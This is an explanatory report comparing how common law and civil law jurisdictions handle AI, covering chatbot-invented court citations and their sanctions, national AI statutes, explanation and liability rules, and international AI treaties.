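Some judges have used chatbots without waiting for a court policy. In 2024 a Dutch judge deciding a dispute between neighbours used ChatGPT to estimate how long solar panels last. In the same year Judge Kevin Newsom of a federal appeals court in Atlanta asked chatbots whether installing a trampoline in the ground counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. Newsom published his questions and the answers in a separate opinion and explained that the court had not needed them to decide the case. The Dutch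 judge relied on the estimate, and critics objected that the parties had had no chance to respond to it. A judge-led system makes that mistake easier, because the judge can bring in information that neither side has offered. In principle, Dutch and German procedure both entitle the parties to comment on the facts that decide their case.

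## Why do most recorded cases of AI-invented citations come from common law courts?

Two American judges withdrew error-filled orders in 2025 after their staff had used chatbots, but invented citations come far more often from the parties. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of court decisions from dozens of countries that deal with false material generated by AI, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started the database in April 2025. It is the closest thing to a direct count of AI errors in common law and civil law courts.

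Lim and Akdemir found that about 89% of the entries came from common law countries and the rest from civil law countries. About three-quarters of the common law entries, or two-thirds of all entries, came from the United States.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed Charlotin's file in October, when it held 2,184 cases. Of these, 1,492 (68%) were American, so the American share has hardly changed.

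### Does precedent give a chatbot more to invent?

Lim and Akdemir attribute the gap to the binding force of precedent. Each side in a common law case has a strong reason to look for a decision in its favour, and litigants increasingly ask a chatbot to find one. Chatbots write by predicting likely words, and because case names, courts and dates follow a simple pattern, they can easily produce a convincing citation whether or not the case exists.

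The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Lawyers for an injured airline passenger filed a brief that cited at least six decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the court asked for copies, they submitted texts that ChatGPT had also written.

Tests of language models support part of the explanation. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* reports how several models did on the exam's writing task in Japan, a civil law country. A law graduate judged 66.9% of their references to precedents false, against 14.8% of their references to statutes. The gap is large, though the models, which included OpenAI's o3, are well behind today's, and some prompts seem to have supplied the relevant law.

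Models do not cite cases in every legal answer, though. *Place Matters* (2025) tested three models on questions about everyday legal problems in places such as Los Angeles and London. The models relied on statutes, codes and regulations in 88.5% of the answers and on case law in only 1.4%. Just 0.5% of the answers named a law that did not exist. People in common law countries probably come across invented cases mainly when they have to argue in court.

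An invented article of a code is also easier to spot than an invented case. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for errors by legal AI systems, gives the example of a citation to article 1300 of a civil code that has only 1,260 articles, the number in China's. A reader can reject that citation without searching a database.

Two Canadian disputes from spring 2025, both in Charlotin's database, illustrate the difference. In British Columbia, a common law province, a woman without a lawyer cited three Supreme Court decisions and a tribunal ruling that did not exist. In Quebec, a landlord used ChatGPT to translate articles of the province's civil code and got a completely different meaning. AI can invent statutes too. In the same weeks, Israeli prosecutors cited an invented law on "institutional computers".

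### Other explanations for the gap

A false citation enters the database only if a judge notices it and connects it with AI in a written decision that becomes public. Charlotin must then find the decision himself or have someone refer it to him. Most of these steps are easier in the United States.

Publication probably makes the biggest difference. American federal courts put even minor procedural orders online, and Charlotin says his American coverage is strong because court information is more accessible there. In Germany, judges decide whether a decision deserves publication, according to Arbeitskreis Informationsfreiheit's *Veröffentlichung von Gerichtsentscheidungen* (2026), a report by German freedom of information officials. The legal scholar Hanjo Hamann has estimated that only about 1% of German decisions are published. If only a random 1% of the 1,492 American decisions in the database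 had been published, it would contain about 15 of them. The Canadian legal magazine Slaw reports that some countries have no online case database at all.

People without lawyers make up 59% of the American entries and 64% of a separate British list that the barrister Matthew Lee keeps (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) suggests that the questions these people ask AI may produce more invented law, because they describe their problems in vague or mistaken terms. Germany requires a lawyer in its regional courts and above, which keeps people without lawyers out of the courts whose judgments are most likely to appear.

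But lawyers alone account for 587 American entries, more than twice the number from all civil law countries combined if those countries still supply 11% of the total. Self-representation therefore cannot explain most of the gap. The number of lawyers who work with little support may matter more. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, found that most of the American lawyers in the database worked alone or in small firms, and the lawyers in *Mata* blamed their limited research subscription.

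AI-written filings are also common enough in Germany to cause concern. *AI slop in the legal sector* (2026), by the legal software company Noxtua, describes a custody case in which a parent without a lawyer filed a 38-page, citation-filled attack on an expert's report. Members of the Bundestag have asked the government about AI-written applications that burden the social courts. Few such filings seem to reach the database. Since January 2026, Germans have been able to bring most claims of up to €10,000 without a lawyer, double the previous limit, so German judges will probably see more AI-written filings.

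How judges find the law matters too. German and French judges must know and apply the law themselves, whatever the parties cite. In April 2025, the appeal court in Celle could not verify four references that a lawyer had given it, so it did not rely on them. Common law judges depend more on the parties' research, so a false citation is more likely to affect the result. The opponent has to search for the case and has good reason to expose the error. In British Columbia, the tribunal ordered the woman to pay her opponent 500 Canadian dollars for the time he had wasted searching. Legal tradition contributes here through procedure, not through the binding force of precedent.

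English-language coverage is a weaker explanation than it may seem. Charlotin is French and works in Paris, so he is unlikely to overlook French cases because of the language. Israeli judges write in Hebrew, yet two of 18 consecutive entries from late April and early May 2025 were Israeli cases. Israel's law mixes the two traditions, but its Supreme Court's rulings bind lower courts. Personal contacts may matter more. Several American entries credit the same person, Jesse Schaefer, and a country without such a volunteer will appear to have fewer errors.

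The number of recorded cases also varies among common law countries. Lee's British list reached 100 entries in October 2026, although he warns that some are only suspected AI errors. Relative to population, the United States has about three times as many, even though English courts follow precedent at least as strictly as American ones. Precedent probably explains some of the difference between common law and civil law countries, but publication alone could explain most of it.

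### What a fair rate would need

*AI Hallucination in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to lawyers, compared about 955 recorded American cases with roughly 40 million lawsuits filed since the start of 2023, a rate of about one in 41,000. This rate includes only the errors that courts caught, and no comparable figure seems to exist for a civil law country.

To compare countries fairly, researchers would have to check every citation in a random sample of filings from each, whether or not a judge had noticed a problem. They would also need separate figures for lawyers and for people representing themselves, and for each level of court.

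Researchers would also have to calculate the rate of false citations both per filing and per citation. Suppose English filings cite 20 cases on average and German filings five, and one citation in 1,000 is false in both countries. One English filing in 50 would then contain a false case, against one German filing in 200. The rate per filing would show how much trouble the errors cause for courts. The identical rate per citation would show that English lawyers were no more careless than German lawyers and simply cited more cases. The precedent explanation predicts this result, but nobody has tested it.

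Finding invented citations in court filings is feasible in the United States. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that compare citations with court records. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, gathered more than 1,000 filings with invented citations, partly from other people's lists. In Germany outsiders cannot read the parties' filings, so the courts would have to do the checking. A program there would also struggle to tell an invented decision from a real but unpublished one.

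Even the trend over time is uncertain. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Robert reports that cases in the database have since fallen, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI.

Delays in recording cases may explain some of the fall. By those figures, about 944 entries date from before 2026, but Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) counted only 719 in December 2025. Many older decisions evidently reached the database months late, and recent ones may also arrive late.

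### Who punishes an invented citation?

In the leading English ruling, *Ayinde* (June 2025), the High Court considered two lawsuits together, one of which cited 45 cases, 18 of them nonexistent. The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, and warned that the worst offenders could face contempt proceedings. They referred the lawyers involved to their regulators. The duty to check came from the regulators' codes of conduct, which the court enforced using a power established by case law.

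Lawyers have continued to cite invented cases despite the warning. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report from November 2026 that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory".

American judges more often impose the penalty themselves. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. In *Mata*, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". He was interpreting a written rule, much as a civil law judge would.

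In American cases where courts ordered lawyers to pay, Vaquill puts the median amount at $3,000 and the highest at about $110,000, including the other side's legal fees. Penalties also depend on honesty. *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that the Fifth Circuit imposed $2,500 on a lawyer who had answered its questions evasively, and said that a franker lawyer would probably have received less. Rule 11 also binds people without lawyers, but many of them receive only a warning.

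In 2025, a family court in Cologne, Germany, found that a lawyer's brief contained invented sources. Rechtsanwaltskammer Köln's *Kammerforum digital* (2026), the local bar association's journal, describes the case as one of the first to become public. The court treated the brief as a breach of the Federal Lawyers' Act, which forbids lawyers to knowingly spread falsehoods, and told the lawyer not to do it again. It did not fine him, because German civil courts cannot fine a lawyer for a bad brief; bar associations and special lawyers' courts handle discipline. Judges have more power over the experts they appoint. Charlotin lists a case in which a Darmstadt court reduced an expert's fee to nothing.

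French courts had not sanctioned anyone for AI-invented citations by March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), although false case references had begun to appear in French cases. The Code of Civil Procedure allows a fine of up to €10,000 for abusive litigation, but it falls on the party rather than the lawyer. As in Germany, the legal profession disciplines its own members.

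Civil law courts can also fine lawyers. In April 2023, two months before the *Mata* ruling, Brazil's top electoral court fined a lawyer 2,604 reais for bad-faith litigation. He was acting on his own behalf and had filed a fable he had written with ChatGPT.

Lim and Akdemir find relatively little anxiety in Chinese courts about AI hallucinations, which fits their view that Chinese judges have less lawmaking authority to protect. This is hard to check because too few judgments are published.

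| Country | Source of the duty to check | Who can penalise a lawyer | Response so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Professional codes of conduct | Regulators; the court in cases of contempt | Criticism and referral |
| United States | Written court rules and professional rules | The judge, and state disciplinary bodies | Warnings, fines and some suspensions |
| Germany | Federal Lawyers' Act | Bar associations and lawyers' courts | Criticism, or ignoring the citation |
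| France | Professional rules | The bar's disciplinary bodies | No sanctions by March 2026 |

All four countries base the duty on written rules but differ mainly in who enforces it, which also affects which cases enter the database. An American judge who penalises a lawyer under Rule 11 has to explain the decision in an order, which can then become an entry. When a German judge reports a lawyer to the bar association, the proceedings usually remain confidential.

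## Is legal tradition the cause, or something else?

Common law courts record far more invented citations than civil law courts, but they also publish far more decisions, so the counts alone do not establish how much of the difference is due to legal tradition. Differences in liability, explanation and human review are also hard to attribute to tradition. It can help to compare places that are similar in most ways except legal tradition, and places that share a tradition but differ in something else, such as EU membership.

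### Ireland, France and Britain

Ireland is a common law country inside the EU, so a comparison with France holds most AI legislation constant. Lynch and Davis (2026) explain in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing by the Irish parliament's research service, that the Irish bill added no duties for companies. Its 139 sections dealt with enforcement: a new AI Office, powers for existing regulators, a procedure for imposing fines, and criminal penalties. According to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), parliament passed the bill without amendment. The president signed it on 21 July 2026, about a month after its publication.

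A rejected loan applicant therefore has the same GDPR rights in Dublin as in Paris. Legal tradition matters more once somebody sues. Irish courts, like English and American ones, have long allowed discovery of the other side's documents. The EU's new rules on disclosure in product cases, which German businesses attacked as foreign to their procedure, will change much less in Ireland. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) reported that Ireland was still drafting its version in May.

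In *Producer pays*, Grehan expects the new directive to lead to many more class actions, in which claimants sue together, and more third-party funding, in which an investor pays for a lawsuit in return for a share of the award. But Ireland's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that old common law rules against profiting from other people's lawsuits still forbid most such funding. In this respect the common law makes it harder to sue an AI company.

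Britain shares Ireland's legal tradition but has left the EU. While both were members, they had the same rules on automated decisions. Britain has since relaxed its rules, which Ireland could not have done alone. Their product liability laws are about to diverge too. Britain still uses its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the EU's 1985 directive into effect, and it is uncertain whether that act covers software supplied on its own. Once Ireland enacts the new directive, someone injured by faulty software in Dublin will have a product claim that someone in Liverpool may not. Brexit is the closest thing to an experiment in this field, and it suggests that EU membership is the cause.

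### Quebec and Louisiana

Quebec's private law rests on a civil code, while the other Canadian provinces follow the common law. All of them share a federal parliament, a Supreme Court and a constitutional charter of rights.

Since September 2023, a business in Quebec that makes a decision about someone entirely by automated means has had to tell them so by the time it announces the decision. On request, it must disclose the personal information it used and the reasons and main factors behind the decision. It must also let the person put their case to an employee who can review the decision. Unlike the GDPR's Article 22, the Quebec rule applies even if the decision has no legal or similarly serious effect. A customer in Toronto rejected by an insurer's software relies mainly on the federal privacy act, which has no comparable provision.

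Legal tradition may not be the reason Quebec gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Quebec's privacy statute does build on articles of its civil code, but the drafters of the 2023 rules drew heavily on the GDPR. The Canadian government also proposed a similar right for the whole country, in a bill that included an AI and Data Act. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when then prime minister Justin Trudeau had parliament suspended. A mostly common law country thus came fairly close to adopting the right, and failed for reasons that had little to do with law.

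Liability law shows more clearly how the rules of an inherited code can diverge. France, Quebec and Louisiana all have a provision, French in origin, on harm caused by things in a person's keeping. In France, it makes the owner of a kitchen robot liable to a guest the robot scalds, even if the owner did nothing wrong. Quebec's code covers harm from the "autonomous act" of a thing, which fits a robot well, but the owner can avoid liability by proving she was not at fault.

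Louisiana's Supreme Court adopted strict liability in 1975, in a case about a diseased tree that fell on a neighbour's car. In 1996 the state legislature changed the rule, and an injured person must now prove that the owner knew or should have known of the defect. That is essentially the negligence rule of the surrounding common law states. The same French idea has produced three different rules, and Louisiana's suggests that a legislature may care more about what neighbouring states do than about where its code came from.

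### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea both have civil codes that draw heavily on German law, and La Porta and colleagues put both in their German family. Both are rich democracies with large technology industries, and both governments want to catch up in AI, yet they chose different AI statutes.

Japan's AI act, which parliament passed in May 2025, mainly promotes research and use. It set up a strategy body under the prime minister, and companies are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful practices and advise companies, but the act has no fines. Japan's general privacy law does not give people a right to an explanation of an automated decision, though banking supervisors expect banks to explain why they refused a loan.

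South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, imposes duties on companies that supply "high-impact" AI for uses such as medical care, hiring and loan decisions. They must manage risks, provide human supervision and, as far as technically feasible, be able to explain the system's results and the main criteria behind them. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so the gap with Japan is smaller in practice than in the legal texts. Since March 2024, Korean privacy law has also let people demand an explanation of fully automated decisions and, in some cases, refuse them.

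South Korea and Japan share a legal tradition but have different rules. One possible reason is that South Korea's Constitutional Court recognised a constitutional right to control one's personal information in 2005, much as Germany's had in 1983, while Japan's Supreme Court has not recognised so broad a right.

### Ten jurisdictions compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026. Its last column concerns a person who has been injured.

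| Jurisdiction | Tradition | General AI statute | Right to an explanation | Right to human review | Main liability route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Civil | EU AI Act | GDPR, plus national rules for public algorithms | GDPR | EU product liability; strict liability of a thing's keeper |
| Germany | Civil | EU AI Act | GDPR | GDPR, plus limits on automation by authorities | EU product liability; fault |
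| Estonia | Civil | EU AI Act | GDPR | GDPR, plus a right to contact an official | EU product liability; fault, which the defendant must disprove |
| Ireland | Common | EU AI Act | GDPR | GDPR | EU product liability; negligence |
| Britain | Common (Scotland is mixed) | None | Data protection law | On request, for significant automated decisions | 1987 product liability act; negligence |
| United States | Common, except Louisiana | None at federal level | Credit refusals; more in some states | Some states and fields | State product liability; negligence |
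| Quebec | Mixed | None | Any fully automated decision | Chance to put one's case to an employee | Civil code: product safety defects; fault |
| Japan | Civil | 2025 act without fines | No general right | No general right | Product liability act; fault |
| South Korea | Civil | AI Basic Act | Fully automated decisions | Some fully automated decisions | Product liability act; fault |
| China | Civil | None, but rules for particular technologies | Decisions with a major effect | Right to refuse solely automated decisions | Civil code: defective products; fault for services |

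The explanation and human review columns show no clear division by tradition. Ireland and Britain have general rights, and Japan does not. The liability column shows no clear division either. Every jurisdiction combines some form of product liability with a fault-based rule, and the main exception, strict liability for the keeper of a thing, separates France from the other civil law countries.

The column on AI statutes gives the theory some support. All the jurisdictions with a general AI statute have civil law systems except Ireland, which received its statute from the EU. Cullen International, a research firm, found in December 2025 that only three of the 14 jurisdictions it surveyed had comprehensive AI legislation. The EU and South Korea clearly qualify, and Japan is the most likely third. The survey also covered Australia, India, Singapore, Britain and the United States, none of which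 had passed a general AI act by then.

Countries fall into different groups when they are compared by how they regulate, and not just by whether they have a statute. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) classified five early sets of rules. It put the United States and China together because both focused on particular technologies, such as generative AI, and grouped the EU with Canada and Brazil because they regulated both technologies and uses. Each group contains a common law and a civil law jurisdiction. But Trump revoked the American text, President Biden's executive order, in January 2025, and the Canadian bill lapsed that month.

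### American statutes and European case law

American states now write the kind of detailed rules one would expect from a civil law country. Colorado and California have laws on automated decisions. In September 2025, California also passed an act that requires developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Texas bans AI systems developed with the intent to encourage self-harm or unlawful discrimination. The state attorney general enforces each of these last three laws, and injured people cannot sue under them.

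*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports signs of an emerging consensus on frontier AI (the most capable models) that centres on such published safety plans. The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for them from the largest developers. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

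Congress has quickly moved in the same direction. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft law that would preempt, or override, some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the override covered state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, and the draft also included a voluntary federal testing programme. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good.

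Six months later, three serious bills were on the table, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much they demand:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
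- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties.

None of these bills has become law, and most bills in Congress never do. Still, a common law country that required approval before release would contradict the prediction that such countries act mainly after harm. Hashim and colleagues add that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the practice may have changed before the law.

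Britain has legislated in advance too. Under a 2018 act, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate people injured while the car was driving itself, and the victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless.

In the EU, judges have supplied much of the content of the written law, as the Court of Justice did for the GDPR in CK's and OQ's cases. National courts must follow such rulings, so a German lawyer advising a credit agency studies precedents much as an American lawyer would. Courts will have to do the same for the AI Act, which requires, for example, that high-risk systems achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Technical standards will fill in some of the detail, but courts will have to settle disputes about the rest.

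### Weighing the rival causes

EU membership explains more of the table than any other single factor. It gives four of the ten jurisdictions the same AI statute and the same basic rights. It also brought a civil law rule into common law countries. France restricted automated decisions in its data protection act of 1978, the EU adopted a version of the idea in 1995, and Ireland and Britain then had to apply it. EU law also spread beyond the members, since Quebec's legislators borrowed from the GDPR and the Chinese law uses similar wording. Bradford and colleagues found similar copying in antitrust law. But EU influence cannot explain the American duty to give reasons for refusing credit, which dates from the 1970s.

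Constitutional rights also affect oversight in ways that legal tradition does not explain. Two European rulings from 2020 come close to a controlled comparison, because both applied the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty separate from the EU. A court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to flag possible welfare fraud, finding the law behind it too opaque to justify the intrusion. The English Court of Appeal ruled against police use of live facial recognition in South Wales, partly because the rules left officers too much freedom to choose whom to look for and where. A civil law court and a common law court both required rules that limited what the authorities could do. American litigants cannot rely on the convention, and in libel cases their own constitution protects AI companies through the First Amendment.

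Litigation rules are harder to separate from legal tradition because some of them are part of it. Derek Mobley says that software from the company Workday helped reject him for more than 100 jobs, and in May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed him to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age discrimination lawsuit. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated, but a company facing a case of that size has a strong reason to check its product. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), Britain's Supreme Court blocked a claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users over secret tracking, because each user would have had to show some damage. Irish judges, like English ones, decide nearly all injury claims without a jury. So juries and mass claims set American law apart, but all three countries have discovery.

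Industrial policy explains the timing of regulation well. The American government has worried that regulation would slow AI development, and CSIS reports that it opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI. According to Bullock, the White House mainly tried to override state safety laws until April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities changed the debate. American legal tradition did not change between March and May. The EU's postponement of its high-risk rules and the Hangzhou court's concern for the AI industry also fit this explanation. Industrial policy is worse at predicting which places regulate most. California has some of the strictest rules in the United States, even though it is home to most of the leading AI companies.

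### The objection about China

Political system is the hardest cause to isolate, because China differs from the common law countries in both law and government. Lim and Akdemir consider the objection that their comparison of common law and Chinese courts confuses the difference between adversarial and judge-led procedure with the difference between liberal democracy and authoritarian rule. Comparing common law courts with French or German ones would isolate the difference in procedure.

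They reply that they study how countries use the same words with different meanings, which is easiest to see between systems with different foundations. They also reply that law and politics cannot be separated in the way the critic assumes. In their view, adversarial procedure embodies liberal ideas about individual autonomy and limits on the state, while in China socialist ideas about the state define what a court is for. They also answer readers who would reject the comparison because China has a weaker rule of law. They argue that describing how Chinese courts use AI does not mean endorsing it, and that negotiators need to understand it.

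Their first reply answers their own question but counts against legal tradition as the cause here. If European civil law courts understand AI principles much as common law courts do, as Lim and Akdemir expect, then civil law cannot be what makes China different. Their second reply is less convincing for private law, where the same legal tradition can evidently serve very different governments. Taiwan's civil code goes back to the one China's Nationalist government enacted around 1930, and it survived decades of martial law and the move to democracy. South Korea's code also outlasted its dictatorship.

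Taiwan is also a useful comparison because it shares a language and much legal history with China. Taiwanese law requires courts to publish their judgments, while Chinese courts publish selectively. This difference follows the type of government, as does the monitoring of judges through systems such as Faxin. Lim and Akdemir have a stronger case here, because supervising judges is a political matter, unlike deciding who pays for an injury.

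### Which differences survive?

Ten jurisdictions are too few for a statistical test, and not all of them are independent cases. The four EU members share one AI Act, so they count once. If Quebec is counted as part of Canada, seven cases remain: the EU, China, Japan and South Korea on the mainly civil law side, and the United States, Britain and Canada on the mainly common law side. Three of the seven have a general AI statute, and all three are on the civil law side. If legislatures had adopted those statutes at random, this would still happen in 4 of the 35 possible combinations, or about 11% of the time. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they rule out chance. The result would also change with every country added or left out, and there are nearly as many rival causes as cases.

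With that caution, the differences most plausibly due to legal tradition are procedural. Ireland, Britain and the United States differ in EU membership, constitution and industrial policy, yet in all three an injured person can normally obtain the other side's documents through discovery. German claimants traditionally could not, and the new directive changes this only for product liability claims. Common law judges also depend more on the parties' legal research, which makes an invented citation more dangerous.

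Civil law countries retain only a weak lead in passing general AI statutes, and passing any one of the three bills in Congress could end it. Rights to an explanation and to human review do not follow legal tradition after accounting for the EU's influence. The choice between fault and strict liability does not follow tradition either, since France, Quebec and Louisiana differ on it even though their civil law has a common source.

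Comparisons within a single country hold more constant than comparisons between countries, but they offer few civil law jurisdictions to study. Only one of Canada's ten provinces and one of the fifty US states have a civil law tradition.

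## What do the differences mean for international agreements?

If legal tradition explains only some procedural differences, governments negotiating a treaty on AI have less need to reconcile civil law codes with common law precedents than one might expect. But they still have to agree on what the treaty's words mean, what it obliges them to do, and what happens when a company in one country harms someone in another.

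### Agreeing on what the words mean

China could promise "transparency" in its courts and keep the promise by showing supervisors, but not litigants, what a system does. Lim and Akdemir expect the same problem with technical standards. For example, Chinese courts could truthfully report that their training data is high-quality because officials had removed rulings that conflict with party policy.

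The main proposed remedy is to require each country that joins an AI agreement to file a "local meaning statement" explaining how it puts each key term into practice. For transparency, the country would state whether the parties to a case, the judge's supervisors or both can see how a system was used, and which institutions make sure that they can.

The idea of local meaning statements comes from treaty practice. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state may make a reservation, which excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state. States also issue interpretive declarations, which only explain how they understand a provision. Both are optional, but local meaning statements would be compulsory.

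The history of reservations suggests that the statements could make disagreements public but might not resolve them. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it reserved the right to execute people for crimes they had committed as minors, which the covenant forbids. Eleven European countries objected, with no effect. The practice ended in 2005 because the US Supreme Court found it unconstitutional.

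A local meaning statement could make things worse, since a country that filed a weak definition could then claim to comply by meeting that definition. The Vienna Convention forbids reservations incompatible with a treaty's object and purpose. Local meaning statements would need a similar limit and someone to apply it.

Lim and Akdemir also want a glossary for the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Each government would state whether "transparency" in its country serves litigants, supervisors, the public or some combination. Other members would check the answers through peer review, which the OECD already uses to monitor laws against foreign bribery. However, China does not belong to the OECD, so the glossary would leave out the country that most needs one. The G20, which includes China, adopted principles based on the OECD's in 2019 and might be a better place for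 it.

Periodic reports would then compare the stated meanings with practice, on the model of the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states take turns to report on human rights and receive recommendations from other governments. At China's review in 2024, more than 160 countries asked to speak and each got 45 seconds. The United States did not take part in its own review in November 2025. A similar process for AI would let critics question governments regularly, but they would have little power to make governments answer.

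Lim and Akdemir also suggest building their proposals into existing bodies, such as UNESCO and the international standards organisations. They would also hold dialogues in which judges restate each other's concepts in their own terms. These dialogues could be useful because judges can change some practices without a treaty. For example, Lim and Akdemir think Chinese courts could show the parties a summary of what a system recommended and let them object in writing before the judge decides.

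A treaty could require that affected people be able to see a system's recommendation and respond to it. This requirement would leave much less room for interpretation than the word "transparency" and reduce the need for glossaries, but fewer countries would probably sign it.

### A treaty that lets countries choose the means

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. Non-European countries including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel helped negotiate it, but China did not.

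The treaty requires each country to ensure that:

- people have accessible and effective remedies when AI violates their human rights;
- they can get enough information to contest a decision that a system made or "substantially informed";
- they can complain to a competent authority;
- independent bodies with adequate powers oversee compliance.

"Substantially informed" seems to cover more decisions than "solely" in the GDPR. But according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), each country may decide what the phrase means. The treaty also requires countries to provide remedies only as far as their other international obligations already do.

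According to the explanatory report, negotiators let countries choose how to comply because legal systems and traditions differ. Countries may rely on new legislation, existing laws, guidance or court decisions. The United States could therefore point to the Houston teachers' case and Germany to section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act. The report also allows human review either before or after a decision, which covers both a rule that an official must decide and a right to appeal to one. On liability, it only lists civil claims among the ways to hold people accountable, so each country can choose between fault and strict liability.

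The treaty bridges the two traditions well, mainly because countries that agree on a result can easily accept different ways of reaching it. The negotiators found it much harder to agree on rules for private companies. The treaty binds public authorities directly but lets each country decide whether to apply the same principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures". In a study of the negotiations, GPPi, a Berlin research institute, describes the treaty as a mixture of ambition and compromise.

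Each country must declare which option it has chosen for companies, which makes the declaration an early version of a compulsory local meaning statement. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces three declarations in its entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU will apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act. Norway promises in one sentence to apply them. Ukraine says it will take other appropriate measures but names none, which suggests that requiring a declaration does not guarantee an explanation.

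The treaty allows only one reservation, which lets a federal government limit its commitment to its own areas of authority and encourage its states or provinces to follow. That would suit the United States and Canada, whose states and provinces make many of the relevant rules. It would also leave out much of the law that matters most to someone injured or rejected by an AI system.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. By October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but only the EU, which is not a member state, had ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) announced that ratification on 15 May. No country has withdrawn, including the United States, which signed under President Biden.

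Once the treaty is in force, countries must report on their compliance within two years and periodically after that. No court has the task of interpreting the treaty, so countries must settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Two countries could therefore hold opposite interpretations of "effective remedies" indefinitely.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, avoided the question of means in a different way. Its *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals*, published in December 2025, are non-binding and offer courts everywhere general principles such as transparency and human oversight. Courts in both traditions can easily accept these principles, but so can a court that uses software to monitor its judges. Lim and Akdemir nevertheless consider UNESCO a promising place to agree on definitions, because it has members all over the world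 and already works with courts.

### What made the sales convention work

Countries from both traditions have agreed on detailed private law before. Fewer than ten countries ratified two 1964 conventions on international sales, which mostly Western European governments had drafted. UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, then started again with members from every region. Nearly 100 countries have joined the resulting 1980 convention.

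The UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods avoids terms that belong to one legal system. French law excuses a seller who could not deliver because of *force majeure*, while English lawyers ask whether events have "frustrated" the contract. The convention instead describes an "impediment" beyond the seller's control that he could not reasonably have foreseen or overcome.

Where the convention's drafters could not agree, they left the difference in place. A German buyer can normally insist on delivery, while a common law court will usually award money. The convention entitles the buyer to the goods, but no court has to order delivery if it would not do so under its own law. The drafters also left out the most difficult subjects, including consumer purchases, personal injury and the validity of contracts. Britain has never joined the convention, and many companies use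 their right to exclude it from their contracts.

AI oversight is a less promising subject for international agreement than the sale of goods. Exporters and importers both gain from predictable rules, and a company may be the buyer in one deal and the seller in the next. But a bank will never be in the position of an applicant its software rejects. AI liability rules mainly protect consumers and injured people, whom the sales convention leaves out.

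The same method has worked for AI in contracts. In July 2024 UNCITRAL adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which legislatures can copy into national law, change or ignore. Under the version published with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025), a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the automated system's actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, those actions count as the actions of whoever uses the system to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected. Under an optional article, the other party cannot rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

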